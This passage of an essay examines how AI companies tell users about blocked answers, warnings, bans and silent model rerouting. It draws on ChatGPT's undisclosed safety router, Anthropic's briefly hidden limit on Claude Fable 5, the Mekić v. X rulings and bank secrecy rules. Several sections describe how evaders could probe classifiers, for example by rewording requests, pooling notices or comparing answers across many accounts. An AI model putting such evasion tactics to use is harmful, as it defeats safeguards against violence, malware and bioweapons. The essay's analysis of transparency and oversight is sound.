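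The difference between 42 and 48 isn't statistically significant, and Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mostly put off people with weak cases. An analysis of users' opening messages supports this, since people whose appeals initially looked stronger were more likely to finish. But the experiment was too small to rule out real harm. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the share of appeals granted to a fall of about 5.5, which would have halved that share. The researchers also note that the form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English.

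An AI company could borrow AppealMod's form but should change the questions, which are written on the assumption that the user did something wrong. That was reasonable on r/pics, where moderators rejected about nine in ten appeals, but the novelist has no misconduct to reflect on. A question such as "What were you using the answers for?" would let her mention the book.

The evidence on chatbots is about refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, with many ties. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals because the model lacked the ability or the information won 16% of the time.

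Ethical refusals won 8% of the time on average. Those that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, a large difference by comparison, and those worded more like the prompt won 1.6 points more often. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38% of the time overall, and 27% against an ordinary answer. So a chatbot that helps the novelist with the tension of her scene, but leaves out anything that would work on a real door, would probably annoy her much less than one that refuses.

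Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, against 7% for the rest, so people seem slightly more willing to accept a refusal when the request was plainly risky. Refusals of prompts flagged as violent were an exception, winning 5% of the time, though there were only 234 of them.

These votes measure annoyance, and some annoyance is a sign that the safeguard worked, since a person who wants malware will vote for the model that writes it. The data also can't show whether people reworded the request, gave up or learned the rule. The longer refusals were not assigned at random, and they may have done better because they offered reasons or alternatives, in which case adding length alone would not help. It would be worth running the missing experiment, in which a company randomly varies the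 explanation and counts repeat violations, attempts to get around the block, and successful appeals.

### Three model notices

The notices below come from an invented company. A real company might have to cut details that would help people get past its classifiers.

For a blocked answer, a few lines are enough:

> We didn't answer your last message because an automated check found that it might be asking for help getting a weapon into a building. The check makes mistakes, especially with fiction. This block doesn't count against your account. You can continue the conversation or report a mistake here.

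The third sentence matters most to someone worried about losing her account, but the company must leave it out if it isn't true. If several blocks in a month can lead to a ban, the notice should say that instead.

Blocked-answer notices go most badly wrong when the user is in distress. Suppose that someone writes that they can't go on and asks about an overdose, and the system replies: "Your message violates our self-harm policy. Repeated violations may result in suspension." They have just told somebody how they feel, possibly for the first time, and the response is a threat. The company should use different words for this category:

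> We can't help with that, but we're worried about your safety. If you might hurt yourself soon, please call your local emergency number now. You can also reach a trained listener at any hour on the crisis line below. You haven't done anything wrong, and you can keep talking here.

This version leaves out the rule, the classifier and the appeal. Anyone who wants them can find them behind a link.

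A warning needs more detail, because it stays on the account:

> An automated system flagged your conversation "Concert hall questions". On 3 December, a reviewer read part of it and decided that it broke section 2.1 of our rules, which bans asking for help with bringing weapons into public places. You can use your account as before, but we may suspend it if this happens again. If you think we've made a mistake, you can reply by 3 June and tell us what you were working on. A different reviewer will read your reply and explain their decision.

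The most common problem with these notices is that they describe the rule too vaguely, as in "We detected activity that violates our usage policies. Please review them to avoid losing access." A novelist who has sent hundreds of messages about a massacre can't tell from this which of them was the problem. She might cut the violence from her book, or ask the same question again tomorrow and lose her account. A vague notice does keep the details private if a relative opens her email, but the company can also do that by sending a short email and showing the details only after she logs in.

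After a ban she can't log in, so the notice has to work on its own:

> We closed your account on 4 December 2026. The closure applies in every country and has no end date. In three conversations between 1 and 3 December, you asked how to get a weapon past the door staff at a concert hall and how soon the police would arrive. Our automated system flagged these conversations, and a reviewer then read them. We believe they broke section 2.1 of our terms, which bans seeking help with violence, because we found no sign that the questions were for fiction, research or security work. You can appeal until 4 June 2027 through the link below, which works without an account. Your appeal can include anything we may have missed. A reviewer who took no part in this decision will reply with reasons within 14 days. You can also challenge the decision in court. Until the appeal deadline, you can download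 your conversations from the same page.

This covers the points that Article 17 requires for a breach of the terms. A company that accepts that Article 21 applies to it would also name a dispute settlement body.

Ban notices often leave the user without a workable way to appeal. The company may declare the decision final, or put the appeal form behind a login that the banned user can no longer use. If the link is sent only by email, the user won't see it if the email doesn't arrive. The company should therefore show the same notice and link to anyone who tries to log in to the closed account.

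The novelist can work out exactly what to send from the phrase "no sign that the questions were for fiction." So can an attacker, and anyone can now generate nine chapters of a thriller in a few minutes. The reviewer should ask for something harder to fake, such as the manuscript's edit history or an email to her agent from last spring.

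## Rerouting and other measures users cannot see

A banned user at least knows something has happened. If the company had instead sent the novelist's question about the door staff to a weaker model, she would have received an answer, perhaps a vague one, and might have concluded that the chatbot was not good at writing thrillers. OpenAI has switched people's models without labelling the switch, and Anthropic planned to secretly weaken some answers. Both companies had to explain themselves after users found out.

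### ChatGPT switches models mid-conversation

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, so a person in crisis might well get a better answer.

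OpenAI didn't announce the switching when it began. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that an investigation posted on X on 27 September used technical data from ChatGPT to show that it was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he said that the switches were temporary and decided message by message, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

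Emotional topics cover far more than acute distress. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that harmless personal messages often set off the router, as did questions about the model's persona. The report relied on tests by users, which can't show how often this happened across ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI's post nor Turley's statement gives a figure. The post and the statement were about ChatGPT and didn't mention developers who use OpenAI's models in their own apps.

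Paying subscribers objected most to losing a choice they thought they had paid for. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the router off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI's next reported change, described in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), was an update on 3 October that made the default model better at recognising distress and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. A better default model reduces the need to switch, but it doesn't help users know which model answered them.

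### Coding requests that look like hacking

In early 2026, OpenAI added automated monitoring for cyber risk to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted it. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, an automated summary, adds that OpenAI sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. All it reports about scale is that OpenAI expected little impact on users.

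So programmers had a general warning but still had to work out whether it applied to them. In an April guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) told them to run a command that prints the name of the model in use. If Codex had rerouted them by mistake, they could send feedback, reword anything that sounded like hacking, or verify their identity to get fuller access. But a programmer who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to run the command, and will probably blame the bad code on their own instructions.

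The signs had become more visible by August. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a banner telling users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". Responses slowed down, and in the worst cases Codex blocked the work. Ordinary defensive tasks, such as checking how a program stores its passwords or assessing a known vulnerability, had triggered the flags. OpenAI's example message for the later GPT-5.5 tells users that their chat was flagged, suggests rephrasing the request, and points to the identity check.

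Developers who use OpenAI's API get a different signal. When suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model and return the error code "cyber_policy". The code is brief, but an engineer who sees it can stop looking for a bug in their own software.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had one policy for most flagged requests and a very different one for a small group. Under the main policy, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead if a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened and said it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, someone who opened one session each working day would see about one switch a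 month, though a biologist would see many more.

The hidden policy covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. On 10 June, Willison (2026) quoted the original system card (the safety document published with a model), which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Under the original text, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the measure as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the text ruled out. The methods, which Zvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included altering the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. This would have been harder to detect than ChatGPT's router, because a user who checked the model's name would still have seen Fable 5.

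Anthropic had technically disclosed all this in a 319-page document. Some AI researchers objected to the restriction itself, and others mainly to the secrecy. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the policy contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude to be open about any way it is falling short.

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised. It replaced its description of the safeguard, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). Flagged requests about frontier development now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do, and the user sees a notice. By default, the API blocks a flagged request and returns the category of reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

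Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current arrangement. When a switch happens, users see a notice, the new answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a newspaper article that a novelist attached might trigger one even if nothing she typed did.

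The newer Opus 5 can hand requests to weaker models in the same way, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that "all fallbacks are transparent". This covers model switches, but it doesn't clearly cover response steering, the added instructions that Anthropic described in 2025. If Anthropic still uses them, a user could get an altered answer with no label.

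### Danny Mekić and the account nobody could find

The equivalent practice on social media is shadow banning, in which a platform makes someone's account or posts harder to find without telling them. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic who paid for a premium account on X, shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system wrongly flagged the post as a sign of child sexual exploitation and restricted his account. His name disappeared from search suggestions, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

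Mekić heard about the restriction from other users. He wrote to X, received a stock reply, and sued. X lifted the restriction that month, but its lawyer didn't tell him which post had caused it until January 2024.

The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled in July that X had broken its contract with a user. X had relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the court held were unfair to consumers. The court also found that X had not given the user a proper statement of reasons, as Article 17 of the DSA required. X argued that it handled too many posts to explain each restriction, but the judge replied that the DSA places greater obligations on large platforms.

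The court ordered X to pay Mekić $1.87, his subscription fee for the restricted period, and to give him a working point of contact. It refused to order a new statement of reasons because he had learned the reason by then. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls the $1.87 the first damages award under the DSA, but the court based it on breach of contract. X complained at the hearing that the small-claims procedure allowed no appeal.

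Mekić got much more from a separate case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people in the EU a right to see the personal data a company holds about them. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and disclose his labels, "reputation scores" and internal moderation records, or pay €4,000 a day. X offered him some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. In March 2025 the court upheld the penalties.

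X eventually released the moderation notes with large parts blacked out, and its appeal against the disclosure order reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In April 2026, after reading the full notes, the judges rejected most of X's trade secret claims. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that a general fear of evasion wasn't enough, and that X had to show a concrete risk for what it withheld. X could leave out employees' names and give only the day of each automated action, since exact times might show bot operators how fast its systems react.

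In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the ruling applied existing law to one set of facts. The ruling could still matter a great deal for chatbots. Lawyers disagree about whether a private chat falls under Article 17, but the GDPR's right of access doesn't depend on whether it does. A novelist in the EU could ask for the labels and scores attached to her account, and the company would need specific grounds to withhold them.

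But the novelist would first have to suspect something. Leerssen notes that anyone can test whether a search still finds an account, while subtler restrictions are much harder to prove. A weakened chatbot answer is even harder to prove, because she can't compare it with the answer she would otherwise have received.

### The case for silence, and its costs

Anthropic defended its hidden limit partly on grounds of accuracy. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower and produce "very few false positives". If that's right, hiding the limit would have spared some innocent users from being blocked.

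I think this is the best argument for silence, but nobody outside the company can check it. Secrecy also stops wrongly flagged users from reporting mistakes, and Anthropic uses those reports to improve its classifiers. It doesn't reliably stop attackers from finding out either, because a determined attacker can send the same request through several accounts and compare the answers, which few novelists would think to do.

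Not telling users also avoids interrupting them. Turley compared safety routing with ChatGPT's existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model, and few users would want a notice every time that happened. The comparison holds when users let the system choose and get a model at least as good, but not when they picked a particular model or when the company chose the replacement because it is less capable.

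A more serious concern is that an upset user might take a safety label as a rebuke. Neutral wording, such as "Another model answered this message", would mostly prevent this. Finding out weeks later that the chatbot had been switching models whenever she was upset might hurt her more than the label would.

Despite these benefits, a hidden switch means that people pay for one product and get another. Mekić lost $1.87, but a business can send Claude thousands of requests a day. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. Customers need to know which requests the safeguards stopped so they can check the bill, even though a company could fairly reply that they bought a model with safeguards included.

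Hidden limits can also distort research. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of a researcher's 1,000 test questions correctly, but a hidden limit cuts that to 50% on 100 of them. She would measure 86% and publish it as the model's real ability. If she were using the model to compare two ways of training an AI system, and the limit degraded the code for only one of them, she might abandon the better method. When Vals AI tested Fable 5, the company could count the model's refusals separately because they were visible.

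### Labels, answers, logs and terms

A company that decides to disclose these measures has roughly four ways to do it:

| Method | What the user can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each affected answer | That the company changed this answer, and which model wrote it | It can annoy people whose work often triggers flags |
| An answer when the user asks | Which model is active now | She has to suspect a switch first |
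| A log she can open | Every switch in her past conversations | Few people will look unless something seems wrong |
| A general statement in the terms | That the company sometimes does this | She can't tell whether it happened to her |

Telling users which model was responding only if they asked worked especially poorly for ChatGPT, because the router handled each message separately. The question "Which model are you?" might have gone to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling answer. If The Decoder was right that questions about the model's persona triggered the router, asking could even have caused a switch.

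A general statement is necessary but not enough. OpenAI's post of 2 September and the passage in Anthropic's system card were both general statements, yet users of both products still felt deceived. The Mekić ruling also suggests that a company can't rely on a clause letting it reduce a paid service whenever it likes, at least with consumers in the EU.

The label should be the default, backed by a log. The company's systems already record which model wrote each answer, so both are easy to provide. For developers, a field in the API response can serve as both label and log. The log can give the day of each switch without the exact time, as the Amsterdam appeal judges allowed. When the company weakens an answer without changing the model, it should label that too.

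Under the novelist's answer, the label might read:

> A violence check sent this message to a less capable model. You can report a mistake or see all switches in your settings.

If the company worries that this tells an attacker too much, it can remove the mention of violence and still admit that it switched the model.

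## What to withhold from people trying to evade the system

Removing the word "violence" from that label would hide very little, because anyone who has just asked how to get a weapon past door staff can guess which check caught them. More detailed notices are riskier. Each one reveals a little about where the company draws the line, and a person determined to cross it can collect that information. The novelist might see three notices in a month, but somebody with 200 accounts, or a group that shares its notices, could see hundreds and find patterns that no single notice would reveal.

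If a company promises to tell users about every flag, a user who hears nothing can also conclude that the system flagged nothing. That is a good reason not to promise notice of every flag, especially flags that a reviewer hasn't read yet.

The company often can't tell honest users from hostile ones, so it needs one policy for everyone it flags. To set that policy, it has to weigh how many flagged users are honest and how much each group would gain from what it tells them.

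### The 19-to-1 rule

Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts. Innocent people own 950 of them, and the other 50 belong to hostile users who would use an explanation to get past the system. Let *B* be the average benefit of an explanation to an innocent reader, and *H* the average harm from giving one to a hostile reader. Explaining does more good than harm if

950*B* > 50*H*, which means *H* < 19*B*

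*H* counts only the extra harm that the explanation makes possible, because the hostile user has already learned something from the refusal. It should also include harm done by anyone the user shares the explanation with, so one person who posts explanations publicly can raise the average a lot.

For spam, an explanation might be worth $20 to an innocent user and let a hostile one do $100 more damage before the company catches them again. The 950 innocent users would gain $19,000 in total and the 50 hostile ones would do $5,000 more damage, so the company should explain. That holds as long as the extra damage is less than $380 per hostile user.

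For biological weapons, the company should instead withhold the details. Suppose a detailed explanation raises a hostile reader's chance of causing a pandemic by one in a million, and the pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is then $1 million per hostile reader, about 2,600 times the limit. Even if only one of the 1,000 accounts were hostile, that harm would far exceed the roughly $20,000 that the other 999 users would gain in total. A biologist might lose far more than $20 from a wrongly blocked request, but even at $1,000 each, the 950 innocent users would gain only $950,000, against $50 million in expected harm from the 50 hostile users.

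Under this rule, the case for explaining flags weakens as they become more accurate, because the number 19 is the ratio of innocent to hostile accounts among those flagged. If a company flagged 50 innocent accounts and 950 hostile ones, an explanation would be worthwhile only if the harm it did per hostile reader were less than a nineteenth of the good it did per innocent reader. But a company with such accurate flags is more likely to close accounts because of them, and a novelist who has wrongly lost months of drafts needs an explanation far more than one who has lost a single answer.

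The DSA's duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive bulk advertising, which fits this arithmetic because few senders are innocent and many have plenty of accounts. None of the exceptions covers users who might learn how to evade detection, so a company that wanted to withhold details from them would have to rely on the leeway Article 17 gives over how precise the reasons must be.

### How much to disclose

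So far the choice has been between a full explanation and none. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that policymakers should spend less time on whether to require disclosure and more on which information to disclose. Banks and credit bureaus, they point out, reveal the factors behind a lending decision without revealing the exact weights. A chatbot company has at least four levels to choose from:

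| What the company discloses | Example | Use to an honest user | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it acted | "We blocked this answer" | She can report a mistake or look elsewhere | Almost none if the refusal was visible, more if the measure was hidden |
| The broad rule | "Our rule on violence" | She can explain that she is writing fiction | Little, because they know what they asked for |
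| The passage | "Your question about the door staff" | She knows exactly what to explain | It shows which wording attracted attention |
| The score or threshold | "0.87, with a limit of 0.80" | Almost none | It shows how close they are to the line |

The score is the easiest thing to withhold. The novelist can't use a score of 0.87 in her appeal, and her manuscript would help her far more. Someone trying to evade the system, however, could use the score to measure their progress. Auditors need it, and users in the EU may be able to demand it under data protection law, as Danny Mekić did with X. A company that wants to refuse such a request should write down the specific risk beforehand.

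It is harder to decide whether to quote the flagged passage. When an answer is blocked, the user can usually see what she just typed, so quoting it adds little unless the trigger was in a file she attached. But a user banned over hundreds of messages can't defend herself well without seeing the passage. Quoting it therefore helps most after bans, where a person has reviewed the conversation and the company sends the fewest notices.

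The company can also give a partial reason by naming only the broad rule. Suppose this gives an innocent reader 60% of the benefit of a full explanation and enables only 10% of the harm. The net benefit is then 570*B* − 5*H*, compared with 950*B* − 50*H* for the full explanation. The full explanation is best while *H* is below about 8*B*. From there to 114*B*, the company should name only the broad rule, and above that it should give no reason. A company that can give a partial reason should therefore stop giving full ones at a lower *H* than the 19-to-1 rule suggests, but should withhold all reasons only at a much higher *H*.

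With these percentages, the company would have to hide even the broad rule for biological weapons. But 10% is probably far too high here, since a person who has asked about a pathogen learns practically nothing from the word "biology". Cofone and Strandburg note that some factors are so obviously relevant that people will assume they count without being told. So the company can name the subject and withhold the passage and everything more specific.

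### What American banks must keep from their customers

The strongest legal model for staying silent comes from banking. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government when a transaction looks as if it may involve crime. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, includes transactions that are out of character for the customer and that the bank cannot reasonably explain. Plenty of innocent people presumably make such transactions occasionally.

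The bank may not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it. *Disclosure Prohibited*, a page from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes the same ban for money services businesses. If somebody subpoenas a report, the business must refuse to produce it, unless the request comes from FinCEN, a regulator or the police.

The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, issued in September 2026 by five US financial regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC), explains why these reports are kept confidential. Telling customers about a report could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), a law firm's note on the statement, adds that a suspect might destroy evidence,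 move money or flee.

These are reasons to protect an investigation and the people who started it. They have little to do with hiding how a bank detects suspicious payments, so the ban is narrower than people often assume. The regulators say a bank may discuss the underlying facts with the customer, including a transaction's dates, amounts and parties. It may also ask where the money came from and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. This is lawful even if a knowledgeable customer could work out from it that a report exists.

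The regulators issued the statement because people had asked them what bank staff could say. It does not change any legal requirement. Some banks had presumably been saying less than the law allowed. Morrison Foerster warns that the statement gives banks no safe harbour and that they still have to judge each case, so some may continue to say less than they could.

Secrecy harms customers whom the bank wrongly suspects. A federal notice republished by the legal database vLex describes the reports as "generally unproven", but a customer can't correct a report she doesn't know about. The report may still count against her, because filing one amounts to a formal acknowledgement that the customer or transaction carries elevated risk, according to *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article in American Banker. She would also struggle to sue over not being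 told, because the rules published with FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) protect institutions from liability for failing to notify the person they reported.

Banks are allowed, but not required, to explain why they close an account. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to make explanations compulsory. The case for this is good, since banks have little reason to explain voluntarily when saying nothing is easier.

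If a chatbot company followed the banks' strict secrecy rules, it could still tell the novelist that it had closed her account, quote the passage in which she asked about the door staff, and ask what her questions were for. It would have to hide only whether it had reported her. Whether it should stay silent during a police inquiry is a separate question.

But banks can disclose facts more safely than chatbot companies. A bank has checked its customer's identity, and a criminal who has to move money differently may face costs and delays. A banned chatbot user may be able to return under another name and can reword a message with little effort.

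### Secrecy is only one defence

How much a notice helps an evader depends partly on what the classifier measures. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as changing your behaviour to alter an algorithm's estimate without changing what it is meant to estimate. Someone who puts a fitness tracker on a dog is gaming a health score, unlike someone who takes up running. If the novelist learns that she was blocked over practical details and asks for help with the tension of the scene instead, she isn't gaming the classifier, because her request has become safer, as the company wanted.

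A hostile user can easily evade a classifier that reacts to alarming words by asking for the same help in calmer language. A classifier that judges whether the answer would help an attacker is harder to evade, because rewording the request doesn't change the help the attacker needs. Companies can therefore explain more when they have better classifiers.

Bambauer and Zarsky list several defences besides secrecy, such as collecting more data, changing the model often and relying on signals that people can't easily alter. Their example of the last is American highway police, whose guidelines told officers to look for signs of drug couriers such as fast-food bags and a single key on the keyring. Drug rings can learn the list and avoid those signs, but they can't easily hide the smell of some drugs, so the police can use dogs. The police need such methods because they can't rely on secrecy, since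 US constitutional law requires them to document and explain their grounds for every arrest and for most stops and searches.

The same example shows that secrecy can hurt innocent people. Large drug operations know where police have stopped their drivers before, while innocent travellers don't. As the drug rings adapt, police catch fewer of their drivers, and innocent people make up a larger share of those stopped. A hostile group using a chatbot can likewise learn from the refusals it receives, so a policy of silence can leave the novelist, who doesn't test the system, knowing less about it than the group the policy was meant to keep uninformed.

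Theory only partly supports secrecy. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) proved in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that, in a simplified model, hiding a classifier can multiply its owner's mistakes.

Secrecy probably stops many amateurs. Evading the system takes information, time and effort, and a detailed notice provides some of the information. Without it, someone who was only half serious might have given up, even if a professional fraudster might have worked it out within a week. Stopping amateurs matters most for biological weapons, where the company especially wants to avoid helping someone who couldn't succeed alone.

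Cofone and Strandburg think that decision-makers exaggerate the threat of people gaming their systems. An algorithm that combines many factors is hard to game even if people know the factors, because they would have to change several at once, and some, such as income, are hard to change at all. This argument works better for mortgages than for chatbots, where users can easily change every word of a request. Their warning about motives still applies to chatbots. A company that cites safety when it refuses to give reasons also avoids some embarrassing appeals, so outsiders should ask it which detail would help someone evade the system, and how.

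### Delay, coarse reasons and outside review

A company that doesn't want to give full reasons at once can delay the notice, make the reasons less specific, or let an independent body check the decision.

Delay works because information about a classifier goes out of date. If the company has changed its system by the time a notice arrives, an evader learns only what the old version flagged. The evader also may not remember which attempt the notice is about. US law allows a similar delay for bank records. According to The NewsLink Group, a prosecutor can apply to delay telling a customer about a grand jury subpoena for up to 90 days, and can then request extensions of up to 90 days each. A chatbot company could adopt similar limits, for example by postponing notice for 30 days and requiring someone outside the investigating team to approve any extension.

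Delaying notification suits measures the user wouldn't otherwise detect, such as temporarily tighter filters on her account. It doesn't help a novelist whose request is blocked while she is trying to finish a chapter tonight. It also fails for bans, since the user will discover the ban when she next logs in. Where Article 17 of the DSA applies, delaying the reasons for a ban would also be unlawful.

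Users get coarse reasons immediately, but these can easily become too vague to help. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained that Facebook often left users unsure why it had suspended their accounts. A company can test its wording by asking whether an innocent person could tell from the notice what evidence to send. "You broke our community standards" fails. "You broke our rule on violence in your conversations about a concert hall" passes without revealing which sentence triggered the flag.

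An independent body can look at everything, including the score and the threshold, and tell the user only whether the decision stands, so an evader learns almost nothing. The Amsterdam appeal judges did much the same when they read X's full moderation notes before deciding what the company could black out. But outside review takes time, and the novelist can't rebut evidence she hasn't seen. If the reviewers mistake the concert hall in her book for a real one, she may be the only person who can correct them.

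For most kinds of harm, the company should therefore give users only a general reason by default, and also show them the flagged passage when it closes their account. Outside review is most valuable when the company withholds even the passage, as it should for biological weapons.

The independent body could check a random sample of the decisions the company didn't disclose, and it shouldn't wait for complaints before doing so. If 5% of those decisions were mistakes, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of that. This would be enough to test a claim like Anthropic's, that a hidden limit produces very few false positives, and the body wouldn't have to tell any user where the limit is.

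## Sharing flags between the app developer and the model provider

Suppose the novelist had used a writing app to ask her question about the door staff. The app's developer pays for access to another company's model and sends it her question, along with instructions such as "You are a patient editor of crime fiction." The developer may buy that access from the company that made the model or from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Requests may also go through a gateway, a service that connects many apps to many models. If a classifier flags her question, up to four companies may be involved, but she has an account only with the app's developer.

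The developer knows the writer's email address and has all nine chapters, because she wrote them in the app. The provider sees only the text in each request, which might be her last few pages, and perhaps a scrambled ID. But it can compare her request with traffic from thousands of other apps, and only the provider knows how its classifier scored her. If the provider told the developer about the flag, the developer could quickly clear her.

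### What providers send developers

The developer's fastest signal is the refusal itself, which arrives in place of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier on a recent Claude model declines a request, the developer's software receives a response marked "refusal", usually with a category and a one-sentence explanation. Hacking, biology, building rival AI models and attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning each have their own category. A fifth, "general_harms", covers everything else in the usage policy, and some refusals have no category.

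The response also has an HTTP status code that normally means success. If the classifier stopped Claude before it wrote anything, the text is empty, so an app that checks only for errors may show the novelist a blank reply.

OpenAI and Google return errors, which are harder to miss. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to the Gemini API fails with an error, but the adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists the reasons its cloud service gives for blocking a prompt. "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" usually means child sexual abuse material, while "OTHER" gives the developer practically no information.

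A developer shouldn't use Anthropic's prices to judge how far to trust flags in each category, for example when deciding whether to suspend a biology student. Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when Claude has written nothing, because it measures "low volumes of false positives" there, but it doesn't charge for hacking refusals of that kind. If few customers ask about biology, the volume of false positives will be low even if most biology flags are wrong.

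Developers who want to label weaker answers, as the section on rerouting recommends, should have their software check the name of the model that answered, which is in every response. Anthropic's API also marks the first answer after a switch, but for about an hour afterwards, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model, and those responses have no marker. A developer who looks only for the marker would label the novelist's first weakened answer and leave the next ten unlabelled.

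Warnings about a developer's whole account come more slowly, usually by email. Microsoft emails its Azure customers once it has confirmed abuse, and typically lets them explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google may email developers who use the Gemini API to ask about their use case, and includes an appeal link if it suspends them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS, Amazon's cloud company, emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A small company whose account is still registered to a departed founder's address could lose access to its model without anyone having read the warning.

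Some warnings contain too little information for a developer to act on. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes appealing against a warning and explaining the whole project. The reply didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. This is one person's account, but a developer in this position can't warn the right user or correct the right feature.

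OpenAI has a newer kind of alert for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving files. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions and can stop the agent if something looks wrong. Developers can have alerts sent directly to their own systems. Each alert gives the request's ID and one of four categories, such as unintended data access. It also includes a "reason", but according to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, this is a description derived from the category, so it adds no evidence.

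However, OpenAI sensibly warns developers that such a flag doesn't prove the user broke a rule, and asks them to show the error to the user or operator responsible for the task. Providers could give the same instruction for most other flags.

### One identifier per user

An app might have 50,000 users, five of whom are trying to write malware. If the provider can act only against the app as a whole, it has to tolerate the five or cut off everyone. OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a string of characters that the developer attaches to each request to represent one user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious traffic if it doesn't send identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

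OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send user identifiers but doesn't require it. It tells them to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string nobody can directly reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID. If requests go through a gateway, the gateway also has to pass the identifier along. Vercel's gateway lets developers include it.

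A plain hash of a user's email address does not always hide who the user is. The same address always produces the same string, so a provider that already had the novelist's address from a chatbot account could hash it and recognise her in the writing app. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash. The provider could still tell that two requests came from the same user of that app, which is all it needs to block that user.

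When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it completely blocks that user's identifier, which it currently can't unblock. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI's general guidance currently lists suspicious biology and chemistry as grounds for these blocks. A biology student mistakenly blocked from a study app would be stuck, because giving the student a new identifier would undo the block the developer had agreed to support.

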